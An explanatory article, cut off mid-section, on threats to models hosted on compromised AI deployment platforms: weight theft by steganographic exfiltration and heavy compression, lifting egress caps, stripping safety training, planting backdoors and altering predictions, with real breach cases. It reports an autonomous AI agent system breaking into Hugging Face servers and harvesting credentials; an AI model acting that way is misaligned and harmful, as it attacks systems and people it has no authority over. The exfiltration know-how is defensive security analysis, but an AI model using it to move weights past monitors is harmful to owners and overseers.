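# What an attacker who fully controls a deployment platform can do to a hosted AI model

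## What a deployment platform is and what full compromise means

A deployment platform is the set of servers, software and administrative systems that store a trained AI model and answer requests with it. Few organisations run large language models on their own machines. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the accelerators (the specialised chips, mostly GPUs, on which large models run), data and engineering capacity required. Most organisations rent access from a provider, the company that operates the platform. The provider may own the model or host one that a customer supplies. Either way, the provider's administrators can ordinarily read the model's files, change them and switch the service off. Full compromise means that an attacker has those powers over every layer of the platform, including the logs that would otherwise show what the attacker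 did.

In an invented example with realistic sizes, an insurer has fine-tuned a language model by training an existing model further on its own past claims. The model has 70 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes. The model runs on a rented platform and decides 10,000 claims a day, about seven a minute. The insurer is both the model's owner, because it holds the rights to the tuned version, and the customer who relies on its answers.

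### The path of one claim

The insurer's software sends the text of a claim and a secret key that identifies the insurer's account over an encrypted connection. The request first reaches a gateway, a program that checks the key, limits how many requests the account can send, applies content rules and counts tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) for billing. According to Zhou and colleagues, the customer can see what the provider served and how much it charged only through this interface.

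The serving software sits behind the gateway. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes how one open-source serving program divides the work among several processes. One process receives the request and turns the text into tokens. Another decides which requests run at each step and manages the stored intermediate results for text the model has already read. Each GPU has its own worker process, which loads the weights into the GPU's memory and does the calculation. The first process then turns the output back into text and streams it to the customer.

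Large models do not fit on one GPU. In an example from the vLLM documentation, a model with 405 billion parameters takes up roughly 810 gigabytes and is split across sixteen 80-gigabyte GPUs, with about 50 gigabytes on each. By the same arithmetic, the insurer's model needs at least two such GPUs, each holding 70 gigabytes of weights with little room for anything else.

Finally, the platform logs the time, the account and the token count, and some providers also log the insurance claim and the model's answer. So in an ordinary deployment, machines that the insurer does not administer have held the claim, the model's weights and the answer in memory in readable form.

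### The layers beneath and the control plane above

The serving software runs on an operating system, usually inside a virtual machine. A hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer among several virtual ones, runs beneath the virtual machine, and the hardware is at the bottom. Unless the hardware has special protections, whoever controls a lower layer can read and change the memory of everything above it.

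For this reason, researchers have to choose which layers to trust. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) proposes two systems for keeping users' data apart. The basic system treats the serving software as possibly malicious but relies on the operating system and the hypervisor. The stronger one relies on neither and allows for a privileged administrator who inspects processor and GPU memory. *CloakLM* (2026) considers attacks on the hardware beneath these layers. A model owner who rents a virtual machine controls that machine, but not the physical accelerators, the links between them or the neighbouring computers on the same network. An attacker with access to this hardware can reach the weights without breaking any software the owner relies on.

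The control plane manages the running service. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* defines it as the administrative interfaces that create, describe, change and delete resources, whereas the data plane does the service's actual work. When a customer orders a new server, the control plane finds a physical machine with room, attaches network and storage, and issues credentials. The two planes can fail separately. Hugging Face's *Scheduled maintenance* (2026), a notice from a company that hosts models and datasets, warned that customers might be unable to create or change their deployments for five to ten minutes, while models already running would keep serving requests.

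That separation makes a service more reliable, but it gives little protection against an intruder in the control plane, who can replace the running servers. AWS also notes that control planes tend to be the more complicated of the two. AWS is discussing accidental failure, but the same complexity plausibly gives an attacker more to exploit.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability of a model

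Information security traditionally aims to protect a system's confidentiality (its secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers with it) and availability (it works when people need it). Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services*, extend these properties from data to models. A model is confidential as long as nobody unauthorised obtains the weights, and available as long as authorised customers get answers when they need them. Luqman and colleagues observe that no cryptographic measure secures availability, which depends on backups and spare capacity.

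Integrity can be further divided into model integrity and prediction integrity. Model integrity means that the weights and settings in use are those the owner deployed. Prediction integrity means that the customer receives an answer the deployed model would have given to that request. A prediction here is any output, from a yes-or-no decision to a page of text. Vassilev, in a presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an integrity violation by its effect, an incorrect output, which covers both kinds.

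An attacker can change the decision on a claim without changing the model's weights. An attacker at the gateway can change "refuse" to "pay" after the model has finished. An attacker in the serving software can add a sentence to the claim before the model reads it, or send the claim to a different model. A check of the weight files would find nothing wrong in any of these cases, because none of the 70 billion weights has changed. A provider can also replace the model with a compressed version, which changes the weights but gives the same decision on most claims. Zhou and colleagues use a broader term, service integrity, which also requires that the bill match what the service consumed.

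### Degrees of compromise

Attackers differ in how far they reach into the provider's own administration, and the damage they can do depends on it.

| What the attacker holds | Confidentiality of the weights | Integrity of model and predictions | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen customer key | Holds, apart from what answers reveal | Holds | Weakened: the attacker can use up the quota |
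| One tenant's account | Falls for that tenant | Falls for that tenant | Falls for that tenant |
| One server | Falls for every model stored whole on it | Falls for the requests it handles | Weakened: other servers carry on |
| The control plane | Falls for all tenants | Falls for all tenants | Falls for all tenants |
| The whole platform | Falls for all tenants | Falls for all tenants, and the logs with it | Falls for all tenants |

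Suppose one of the insurer's developers leaves a key in published code and a stranger finds it. If the key permits only queries, the stranger can send requests at the insurer's expense and exhaust its allowance, but can't take the weights or change the model's answers to the insurer's own claims. Some keys permit much more. *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, by Hawkins and Thompson, who simulate attacks for IBM, describes a scenario in which a key found this way gives access to an organisation's private datasets on BigML, a machine-learning platform.

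A tenant is a customer organisation with its own account on a shared platform. In another scenario from Hawkins and Thompson, on Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, an attacker obtains a data scientist's access token and can then copy any model available to that account. If the account also has permission to replace and delete deployments, the attacker can compromise integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. This is already close to the worst case for the insurer, but other tenants are unaffected and the provider's logs still record what the account did.

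An attacker who controls one server has gone beyond the tenant's account and reached the machines that run the model. *RealmEye* (2026) describes an intruder who enters a single virtual machine through a flaw in network-facing software or a corrupted component from a supplier, and who can then copy weights, alter results and hide the activity from other software in that machine. Suppose the provider runs four identical copies of the insurer's model on four servers. The captured server handles about 2,500 of the day's 10,000 claims, so the attacker can falsify a quarter of the decisions, or stop the server and remove a quarter of the capacity. But the attacker can steal the whole model, because that server holds all 140 gigabytes of it, unless the model is so large that the provider splits it across several machines.

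An intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 fell somewhere between the compromise of one server and the compromise of the control plane. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system first ran code on a machine that processed datasets. It then took control of the underlying server, collected credentials for the company's cloud and clusters (groups of servers managed together), and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models and verified that its published software was clean.

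This is the company's own account, published while it was still assessing the effect on customers' data. Staff reconstructed the attack from a surviving log of more than 17,000 events. An attacker with full control could have deleted or rewritten such records, so a finding of "no evidence of tampering" would have been much less reliable. This is the main practical difference between the last two rows of the table, because an intruder who holds only the control plane may still leave traces in a logging system that somebody else runs.

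### Hacked providers, dishonest providers and ordinary users

The provider already controls the whole platform, so full control doesn't require a break-in. *Security for Machine Learning-based Systems* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018) accordingly distinguishes an untrustworthy cloud provider from a trustworthy one whose platform another client attacks.

Whether the attacker is an insider or an outsider makes little difference to their technical powers. *Confidential Inference via Ternary Model Partitioning* (2018) lists break-ins and corrupt administrators as routes to the same files and memory snapshots. *Dropbear* (2022), a design for marketplaces in which clients buy predictions from several model owners, treats a malicious owner, a disgruntled employee and an outside intruder alike. It assumes that whoever holds the compromised machines can control and coordinate all of them.

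Dishonest providers and outside intruders have different motives, and what happens after the attack differs too. The dishonest provider in *VerIDeep* (2018) wants to save money, so it compresses the customer's model to cut storage and computation. Asking it for a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model file, proves little, since the provider can report whatever value the customer expects. *PublicCheck* (2022) makes a similar point about counterfeit verification services and rates the dishonest provider, as an insider, much stronger than other attackers. An outside intruder is more likely to want the weights themselves, or to get particular claims paid. The intruder also has to hide from the provider's staff, who will help the customer once they notice the intrusion. Hugging Face, for example, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected servers, which a dishonest provider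 would have no reason to do.

Much research on private inference assumes a weaker attacker, the "honest-but-curious" provider, who runs the service correctly but reads the data that passes through it. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) defends this assumption on the grounds that the provider's business depends on customers' trust, which any detected tampering would destroy. The argument is reasonable, but it works only where customers can detect tampering, and it doesn't apply to an intruder, who has no reputation with those customers to lose.

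A user who only sends queries is in a much weaker position. Such a user sees the text, sometimes its probabilities, and how long a reply takes, but cannot open the weight files or edit another customer's answers. Yet most known attacks start from outside the provider. Of the 25 classes of attack that Zhou and colleagues list, only three are carried out by the provider or an intermediary, such as a reseller that passes requests along. An intermediary can alter every answer it relays, even though it does not have the weights.

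### What full compromise leaves out of reach

According to Zhou and colleagues, a provider-level attacker sees everything inside the provider but not the customer's local state. For the insurer, that state includes any copy of the tuned model on its own storage. If the attacker deletes or corrupts the platform's copy, the insurer can upload the model somewhere else from that local copy. A backup doesn't protect confidentiality, because the insurer can't use it to recover a stolen copy from the attacker.

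If the insurer's software saves its own record of each claim as sent and each decision as received, the attacker also can't rewrite that record, even if they alter the provider's logs. The record only shows what the insurer was told about a claim. To learn what the genuine model would have decided, the insurer would have to run the claim again on a copy it trusts.

The attacker also cannot obtain some keys. Both *Dropbear* and *Confidential Inference via Ternary Model Partitioning* assume that the attacker cannot get the private keys of honest parties, which is reasonable when the parties keep those keys on their own machines. On the platform, a provider can keep keys in a hardware security module, which Luqman and colleagues describe as a device that performs encryption, decryption and key management itself. An attacker with administrative power generally cannot extract a key from a secure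 module, but can order the module to use it. If the insurer's weights are encrypted on disk with such a key, the attacker can have the module decrypt them for as long as the compromise lasts. After the provider regains control, the attacker cannot decrypt anything new, but keeps any data the module has already decrypted.

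## Leaking the model and the data around it

An attacker who controls the running server can copy all 140 gigabytes of the insurer's weights in readable form, even if they are encrypted on disk, because the server has to decrypt them before the model can answer anything.

### Why the weights are readable while the model runs

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers. In each layer, the GPU multiplies the list by large tables of weights. Encrypted weights look like random numbers, and multiplying the list by them would produce noise. So the serving software decrypts the weights when it loads them and keeps them decrypted in GPU memory for as long as the model is in service, which may be months.

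Decrypting each table just before use and wiping it afterwards would add little protection. The decrypted weights would still pass through memory, and the server would need standing permission to use the key. The server would also have to decrypt 140 gigabytes over and over, because an ordinary model uses nearly all its weights for every token it writes. Methods exist for calculating directly on encrypted numbers, but they are far too slow for everyday use with a model this large. Some processors can shield memory from the host's administrators, but an ordinary deployment does not use that protection.

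Encryption on disk therefore protects the weights only from someone who steals a drive or copies a backup without getting the key. An attacker with administrative powers may not need to read GPU memory, since they can have the security module decrypt the files. The same machines hold the configuration files that describe how the weights fit together, so the attacker can run the stolen copy. Copying doesn't change the original model, which goes on deciding seven claims a minute, so the insurer can't tell from its answers that somebody else now has it.

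### A copy and an imitation

An outsider with only a customer key can also try to steal a model by sending it many inputs and training another model on the answers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results of earlier attempts to steal models. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues recovered the exact weights of a logistic classifier, a very simple model, through its public interface. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues recovered the exact final layer of a much larger model. However, imitations of whole language models were typically significantly worse than the originals.

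An imitator learns only from the inputs they send, so copying the insurer's model would take a large supply of realistic claims. The copy would probably agree with the original on common claims and differ on rare ones. The attempt would also be visible, because sending 10,000 claims a day would double the traffic on the insurer's account, and the insurer would pay for it.

A full copy of the model gives the same answers as the original on every input, apart from any randomness in how the software picks words. The thief can also inspect every intermediate calculation and continue training the model from where the owner stopped. The thief doesn't need to send the model any queries to copy it. The main practical problem is moving a very large file out of the building.

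### How long the copying takes

Copying the insurer's 140 gigabytes over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes, and data centre connections are often much faster. An attacker who is afraid of being noticed might send only 1 gigabyte a day, which would take 140 days. The defender's chances of stopping the copying therefore depend largely on how much unexplained traffic can leave before somebody asks about it.

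Brown and colleagues model a cautious attacker of this kind. Their intruder has already reached the unencrypted weights on an inference server but is not physically present, and so cannot carry them out on a USB drive. The provider allows out only as much traffic as its users need, and inspects outgoing data to check that it looks like normal answers. The attacker therefore opens fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights inside the answers that the model sends to them, a technique called steganography. The time this takes, in days, is

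T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the model's size in bits, and c is the fraction of that size left after compression. E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of fake accounts, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the provider has a fixed chance p of noticing the attack each day, an attack that takes T days finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^T.

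The worked example is a model roughly like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes. Brown and colleagues assume 200,000 fake accounts among 100 million daily users, since a larger share would be easy to spot. They set s at one bit in ten, because published methods can hide about 5 bits in an English word that takes up 40. Putting their inputs into the formula gives these times:

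| What each account receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | Under 4 days |
| The text, the image and 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | About 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | Under 4 hours | 7 minutes |

If the chance of detection is 0.1% per day, as the paper also assumes, the text-only attacker has about a 0.25% chance of finishing unnoticed without compression and about an 83% chance with it. If the service also sends images, the attacker would probably succeed with or without compression.

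#### How far a stolen model can shrink

The right-hand column depends on the 32-fold compression. Providers already compress models to serve them more cheaply, with good results up to about four times, but their compressed models still have to run fast. A thief can compress further because the stolen copy doesn't have to run fast, or even be usable until it is repaired.

Brown and colleagues use this freedom. They split the weights into small groups and replace each group with the nearest entry in a short codebook, then do the same for the error that remains. On the receiving side, they rebuild the weights from the codebook and train the model to restore what it lost. They tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model that scored 56.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. At 1.15 bits per weight instead of 16, the repaired model scored 54.9%. The repair took one billion tokens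 of training, about 0.01% of the original amount. A leading conventional method scored 23.5% at the same setting, no better than guessing. A model with random weights also scored at chance after the same repair training, so the ability came from the stolen weights, not the repair.

That is compression of about 14 times (the paper rounds it to 16). At 0.58 bits per weight, or about 28 times, the same model dropped to 48.4%. The larger Qwen2-7B did worse, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 11 times, although Brown and colleagues gave it only a twentieth of the repair training. Neither result supports the claim that a thief can compress a model 32 times and recover nearly all of its performance. At 14 times, the attack on a service with text and images takes eight or nine days instead of under four, and the text-only attack takes more than a year.

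On the other hand, larger models seem easier to compress. For Llama-3-70B, which has as many weights as the insurer's model, numerical error stayed very low even at 0.1 bits per weight, which would be 160-fold compression. But Brown and colleagues measured only how close the rebuilt weights were to the originals. They lacked the computing resources to test how well the rebuilt model worked. It is safer for the insurer to plan for 14-fold compression, which already shrinks 140 gigabytes to about 10 and cuts the theft from 140 days to ten.

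#### Limits on outgoing traffic

In 2024 Greenblatt proposed capping the data that can leave an inference server at about the amount customers need, and compressing the model's outputs so that the cap can be lower. The cap works because a model's weights are far larger than the text it produces. Suppose the insurer's model writes 500 words about each of its 10,000 daily claims. At six bytes a word, its answers total 30 megabytes a day. With the cap set there, an attacker who somehow used the entire allowance would need nearly 13 years to copy the uncompressed weights. If the attacker compressed the weights 14-fold, copying them would take about eleven months, which is still a long time to avoid detection.

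Images, voice and video weaken the protection, since a service that sends them needs a much larger upload allowance. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from the machines that produce images and sound, and limiting the connection between them, so that the weights can leave only at the rate needed for text. They also mention inference verification (Rinberg and colleagues, 2025), which checks outgoing answers against what the model should have produced. This makes it harder to hide data in the answers, but the method also assumes that the provider limits uploads.

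Two other defences alter the weights. Brown and colleagues trained a model so that its weights were harder to compress, but gained only 3 to 10%. They also examined an idea from Shlegeris, in which the provider keeps transforming the weights so that pieces copied on different days don't fit together. In a layer where a model works out which words bear on each other, two tables W_Q and W_K affect the output only through their product W_QᵀW_K. If the provider multiplies W_K by a matrix O and W_Q by the inverse transpose of O, both tables change completely but the product stays the same. However, the attacker can calculate the product from any snapshot and use it to line the pieces up. Brown and colleagues did this to recover useful weights for one layer after a few dozen training steps. Recovering a whole model at once proved much harder, so the defence may still slow the attacker down.

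The estimates assume that the chance of detection per day stays the same however much data the attacker moves. They also leave out the computation needed to compress the weights on the provider's own servers, which somebody might notice.

An attacker with full control of the platform is stronger than the one Brown and colleagues assume, which is the larger problem for the insurer. If the provider enforces the cap in software that its own administrators configure, the attacker can lift the cap, and the theft takes 19 minutes again. A cap survives full compromise only if the compromised administrators cannot change it, for example because a physically slow connection or a network device run by a separate organisation enforces it. Even then, a corrupt employee with access to the building can carry the model out on a drive.

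### What a thief can do with the weights

The thief can run the model without paying its owner. The thief still has to rent GPUs, but that costs far less than collecting and labelling years of claims. A competitor could use the copy directly or study it to learn how the insurer makes decisions.

Many criminals get free use more easily by stealing access keys and running hosted models at the victim's expense, a practice known as LLMjacking. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, quotes Google's security researchers, who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and totals of $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. The victim can stop these losses by cancelling the key, whereas a thief who has the weights must pay for hardware but can't be cut off.

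Stolen weights also come without most of the safeguards around a hosted model. The platform enforces content rules at the gateway, limits requests and can close accounts, but it has no control over a stolen copy. The copy will still refuse certain requests because it was trained to, but a thief who holds the weights can train it to stop refusing. This matters a great deal for a general model with abilities that its owner gives only to vetted customers, but little for a claims model.

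The copy may also reveal some of its training data. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text, and the insurer tuned its model on past claims. A thief can prompt the copy about policyholders with no limit on attempts and no log of them.

#### Rehearsing an attack on the live service

A thief who has the weights can also work out inputs that fool the original model. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) studies this for image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input x with a small change δ added, chosen so that the model F gives the attacker's preferred label y. That is, F(x + δ) = y, although F(x) ≠ y. With the weights, the thief can calculate, for every pixel, which direction of change moves the output towards y, take a small step in that direction and repeat. An attacker who can only send queries has to find δ largely by trial and error,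 or build an imitation model and hope that what fools it also fools the original.

Text doesn't allow such tiny steps, so an attack on the insurer's model would have to swap words and phrases, which is harder. But the thief can reword a fraudulent claim thousands of times on their own machines until the copy approves it, and then submit it once. The insurer's logs would contain one unremarkable claim and none of the failed attempts. Prediction integrity would still hold in the strict sense, because the answer came from the deployed model.

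Defences against attackers who know the weights had a poor record when Shan and colleagues wrote. Researchers had broken thirteen published defences by tailoring an attack to each. Training a model on adversarial examples helped somewhat, but it took a lot of computation and made the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Methods with a mathematical guarantee protected only against very small changes to the input and didn't scale to large models.

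### Why a leak cannot be recalled

A provider cannot revoke stolen weights as it can a stolen key, because weights run on any suitable computer, while a key works only as long as a server accepts it. Nobody can establish how many copies of the weights exist or confirm that a thief has deleted theirs. A stolen model loses value as better ones appear, but the owner cannot control how fast that happens.

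The owner can at least prepare to recognise a stolen copy. Brown and colleagues most strongly recommend a forensic watermark, a hidden label spread across the weights that records when and on which server each copy was running. Adding the label to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single GPU, and they could still read the full label after further training on 1.2 million tokens. They did not test it against someone deliberately trying to remove it. The owner needs the suspect weights to read the label, so the method is most useful if the copy turns up in public or in a court case, and a thief who keeps the model private may never be caught this way.

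Replacing the live model is the other option, but it can be very expensive. Shan and colleagues give the example of a collection of 10,015 skin lesion images that took 20 years to gather. Retraining may also fail to stop attacks, because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses, so an input that fools the leaked version often fools its replacement.

Their proposal, Neo, is a partial remedy for this problem. The owner trains several versions of the model on the original data, each with a different set of artificial examples mixed in. The versions give nearly the same answers to ordinary inputs but draw the boundaries between categories in slightly different places. When version 1 leaks, the owner replaces it with version 2 and keeps version 1 as a filter. An adversarial example made with version 1 is fitted closely to that version, so it pushes version 1 towards the attacker's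 label much more strongly than it pushes version 2. An ordinary input affects the two about equally, so Neo rejects inputs that produce a large gap between them. After another breach, version 2 becomes a second filter and version 3 takes over.

Shan and colleagues measure success by the number of breaches a service can recover from before the attacker has collected enough model versions to get past the filters. Across tasks that included face recognition, object recognition and cancer classification, a service could recover from seven to ten breaches with Neo. With the best existing alternative, groups of models trained to have different weaknesses, it could recover from fewer than one. Attackers who knew how Neo worked and adapted to it typically lowered its score by less than one breach.

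These results are strong for the situation Shan and colleagues tested, but a fully compromised platform differs from it in important ways. The owner has to discover the breach before retiring the stolen version, and an attacker who controls the logs can delay that discovery for a long time. Neo also assumes that the attacker can only query the new version. An attacker who is still inside the platform when the owner uploads version 2 can copy it the same day, so ten recoveries could be used up in ten uploads. Shan and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't easily get a very similar model elsewhere, which is doubtful if the insurer started from a publicly available one. They tested image classifiers, so their results are weak evidence about language models. Even at its best, Neo only protects the live service against attacks developed on the stolen copy, and the thief can still use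 the copy for other purposes.

### The Fireworks AI breaches of October 2026

Two intrusions in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which hosts open AI models for more than 10,000 customers, show how such a leak can happen. The intruders used some of the company's internal credentials and later reached its development machines, which is well short of full compromise. Fireworks disclosed much of the damage only in November.

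#### The two intrusions

*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reconstructs the events from the companies' notices. On 6 October Fireworks found somebody using its internal credentials without authorisation. In a limited number of customer accounts, the intruder had reached the settings of evaluation jobs, which contained access keys that customers had stored as secrets. Fireworks said in its first bulletin that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic.

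The later intrusion came through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The company had a security incident on 23 October, and the next day an attacker used it to reach those machines and run an unauthorised program on them, which exposed more customer data. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by Claims Journal, says the breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, though that figure comes from one unnamed person.

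On 9 November Fireworks published a fuller account. Investigators had found that the early October intruder also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". David describes the models as incomplete model weights. The Russian business outlet Инк also lists model weights among the losses from the 24 October intrusion, without calling them incomplete. Fireworks linked the early October intrusion to a financially motivated group but, as Claims Journal reports, did not say who was behind the later one.

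In about five weeks, Fireworks went from reporting no evidence of access to models to reporting a partial theft. The first statement may well have been an honest description of what the company had found by then. But a customer who was reassured by it would have been wrong for a month, even though the attackers hadn't taken control of the investigators' evidence.

How bad the partial theft was depends on what Fireworks meant by "incomplete", and its wording fits two cases. If the attackers got scattered fragments of a large model, the fragments may be worth very little, as Brown and colleagues assume in their scenario. But companies often adapt an open model by training a small add-on file that works only with the original. If the attackers stole such a file, they could download the original for free.

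#### Uber

The best-documented harm to customers involved data and keys, and some of that data was never on Fireworks' own servers. According to David, who draws on the notice Uber filed in Iowa, the attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials on 7 October to read drivers' licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. Uber's alerts never went off. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection. Engadget's *Uber drivers' information stolen in a third-party hack* mistakenly gives that day as the date of the hack. Da Costa's *Hackers Stole Uber Drivers’ License Data Through an AI Vendor* reports that Uber established only on 13 October that the attacker had seen personal information.

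The published victim counts for Uber differ because some cover single states and one covers all the drivers notified. State filings list 3,430 people in South Carolina, 2,567 in Massachusetts and 1,873 in Rhode Island, a total of 7,870. This is a minimum, because Uber also notified drivers in several other states. Инк reports that Uber was notifying nearly 150,000 drivers in all. That is compatible with the state filings, but Инк does not give a source for the figure, and Uber or the remaining states would need to confirm it.

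#### Notion

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open models and to sort customers' conversations with its AI assistant by topic. Its own systems were not breached. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* gives a day-by-day account. Fireworks warned Notion on the evening of 2 November, when the companies still believed only artificial test data was involved. The next morning, Notion disconnected from Fireworks and deleted its files there, but this could not remove the copies the attackers already had. On 6 November Fireworks said that real customer records might have leaked, and by 8 November Notion knew which ones.

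Those copies were transcripts of conversations with the assistant. Arghire (2026) reports in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* that they came from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces and that most could not be traced to a particular customer. A later UA.News article, *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*, gives the figure as about 1% of users. The workspace figure is the better one to use because it matches the other accounts of Notion's notice. It can't be converted into a number of people, because a workspace may belong to one person or to a whole company. The transcripts lacked names and workspace identifiers but kept everything users had typed, including any passwords they had pasted in.

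#### Cursor

Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* describes how one leaked key led to several others at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area that the two companies used to share data. The attacker used that key to copy records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, and some of the records contained other credentials in readable form. The attacker then used those credentials to enter Cursor's internal business tools and take old source code, limited customer-support data and further credentials that users had sent to the support team.

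Cursor's monitoring detected the unusual activity, and the company cancelled the Fireworks key and replaced the exposed credentials. But according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, the attacker already had another credential that allowed publishing to Cursor's add-on marketplace. On 29 October the attacker used it to replace Claude Code, an add-on made by Anthropic, with a tampered copy that tried to install a permanent backdoor on users' computers. The copy stayed up for about 11 hours.

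Cursor's first statement, reported on 30 October in CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*, described the tampered add-on. In a report on 13 November, Cursor traced the attack back to the Fireworks key. By Cursor's figures, the exposed session records involved fewer than 0.05% of its users, and the credentials in those records involved fewer than 0.01% of its customers. Cursor said at most 5,000 people received the tampered add-on. The attacker could probably enter far fewer computers than that, since Cursor said that a key step needed administrator rights and would have failed on most machines.

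David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three cases. Uber's losses are consistent with the credentials stolen in early October, and UA.News connects Notion's losses to the development machines reached on 24 October. In Cursor's case, the public record shows which key the attacker used but not which of the two intrusions exposed it.

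## Altering predictions

An attacker who controls the platform can copy the model's weights without changing how the service runs, but can also change the answers that customers receive. Changing answers takes far less data than copying the model and often requires no access to the weights.

### A definition of service integrity

Zhou and colleagues define what a provider owes its customers. For every request x in a workload X, service integrity requires that

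D(S(x), M∗(x)) ≤ ε and c(S, x) = π(τ_S(x))

The inequality compares the answers of M∗, the model the customer contracted for, with those of S, the system that actually serves the request. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it has many possible answers to x, each with its own probability. M∗(x) is the probability distribution over answers from the contracted model under its published settings, and S(x) is the distribution for the service as it actually runs. Both cover the complete text, including any reasoning hidden from the customer. D is the contract's measure of the distance between the two distributions, and ε is the largest distance the contract allows. ε has to be slightly above zero because the same model produces slightly different numbers on different hardware, or when the server groups requests differently.

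In the equation, τ_S(x) is the number of tokens the service actually used, π is the published price formula, and c(S, x) is the amount charged. A provider that overstates the token count breaks the equation. If it makes the model write pointless hidden tokens but counts them correctly, it breaks the inequality instead. Hidden tokens often outnumber visible ones by more than ten to one, so either kind of cheating could be expensive for the customer.

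Suppose the insurer's contract sets ε at 0.01 and defines D as the largest gap between the probabilities that the genuine model and the service give to any outcome. On a doubtful claim, the genuine model would answer "pay" 2% of the time. If an attacker makes the service answer "pay" every time, D is 0.98, far above the limit. But the insurer receives only one answer, and the genuine model could also have answered "pay". Zhou and colleagues conclude that a customer who sees only individual outputs cannot detect a violation of either condition, though tests on many answers can do better.

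With ε at 0.01, the attacker could also raise every claim's chance of payment by one percentage point without breaking the contract, which would produce up to 100 extra payments a day. But they couldn't use this to get a particular claim paid.

The definition doesn't depend on intent, so an accidental fault can also count as altering a prediction. The definition fits the insurer's case best because a contract can specify the model, the instructions and the settings. People who use a public chatbot have no such contract, and the operator may rewrite its hidden instructions at any time, so it is much harder to say which answers count as altered.

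### Three places to change an answer

S covers everything between the customer's request and the answer. An attacker can therefore interfere before the model, in the model or after it.

| Change | What the attacker must control | Trace that may remain | Would a check of the stored weights reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model: text or settings | The gateway or the serving software | A longer prompt than the customer sent; odd remarks in answers | No |
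| In the model: weights edited on disk | The storage | A changed file | Yes, if the attacker can't falsify the check |
| In the model: weights edited in GPU memory | The running server | Nothing after a restart | No |
| In the model: requests sent to another model | The gateway or the control plane | The other model's files and GPU use | No |
| After the model: words chosen or rewritten | The serving software or the gateway | A decision that contradicts its explanation | No |

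#### Before the model

A model's answer depends on settings, such as how long it may reason before answering, and on all the text it reads. That text usually includes a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator adds to every request. If the model checks claims for fraud, an attacker could add a sentence saying that an investigator has already approved a claim, or remove the page that makes it look suspicious.

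Small changes to how a model is deployed can have large effects, as Anthropic found by accident in March and April 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about its coding tool to three changes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, then reversed this on 7 April. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm from the instruction, but a broader set then found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

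Anthropic says its API and the software that runs the model were unaffected throughout. The weights could have passed every check while the tool's users received worse answers.

An added sentence makes the prompt longer, so the token count on the bill should rise slightly. An attacker with full control can lower the reported count to hide the addition. It is harder to stop the model from occasionally mentioning the added text in an answer.

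#### In the model

Changing what a model does can be very cheap. According to Zhou and colleagues, Qi and colleagues removed the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for under $0.20, through OpenAI's own customisation service. An attacker who holds the weights does not need such a service, and could also train in a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally except when a chosen phrase appears. Zhou and colleagues also cite work in which deliberately trained backdoors survived standard safety training. The insurer should therefore replace a suspect model with its original copy instead of trying to train the fault away.

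A hash of the weight file reveals an edit on disk if the attacker can't falsify the hash, but it doesn't detect an edit to the copy of the weights in GPU memory.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the integrity of stored data from the correctness of the computation. Matching hashes show that nobody has changed the recorded files. To show that a particular answer came from those files, someone has to repeat at least part of the computation. This is meant to expose a substituted model, a fabricated output or a tampered computation.

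A model file can also contain code as well as weights. Zhou and colleagues' definition requires that files run no code beyond the declared calculation. They cite a scan of the models published on Hugging Face that found 91 containing malicious code that ran when the model was loaded. Such code could change requests or answers even when the weights are normal.

#### After the model

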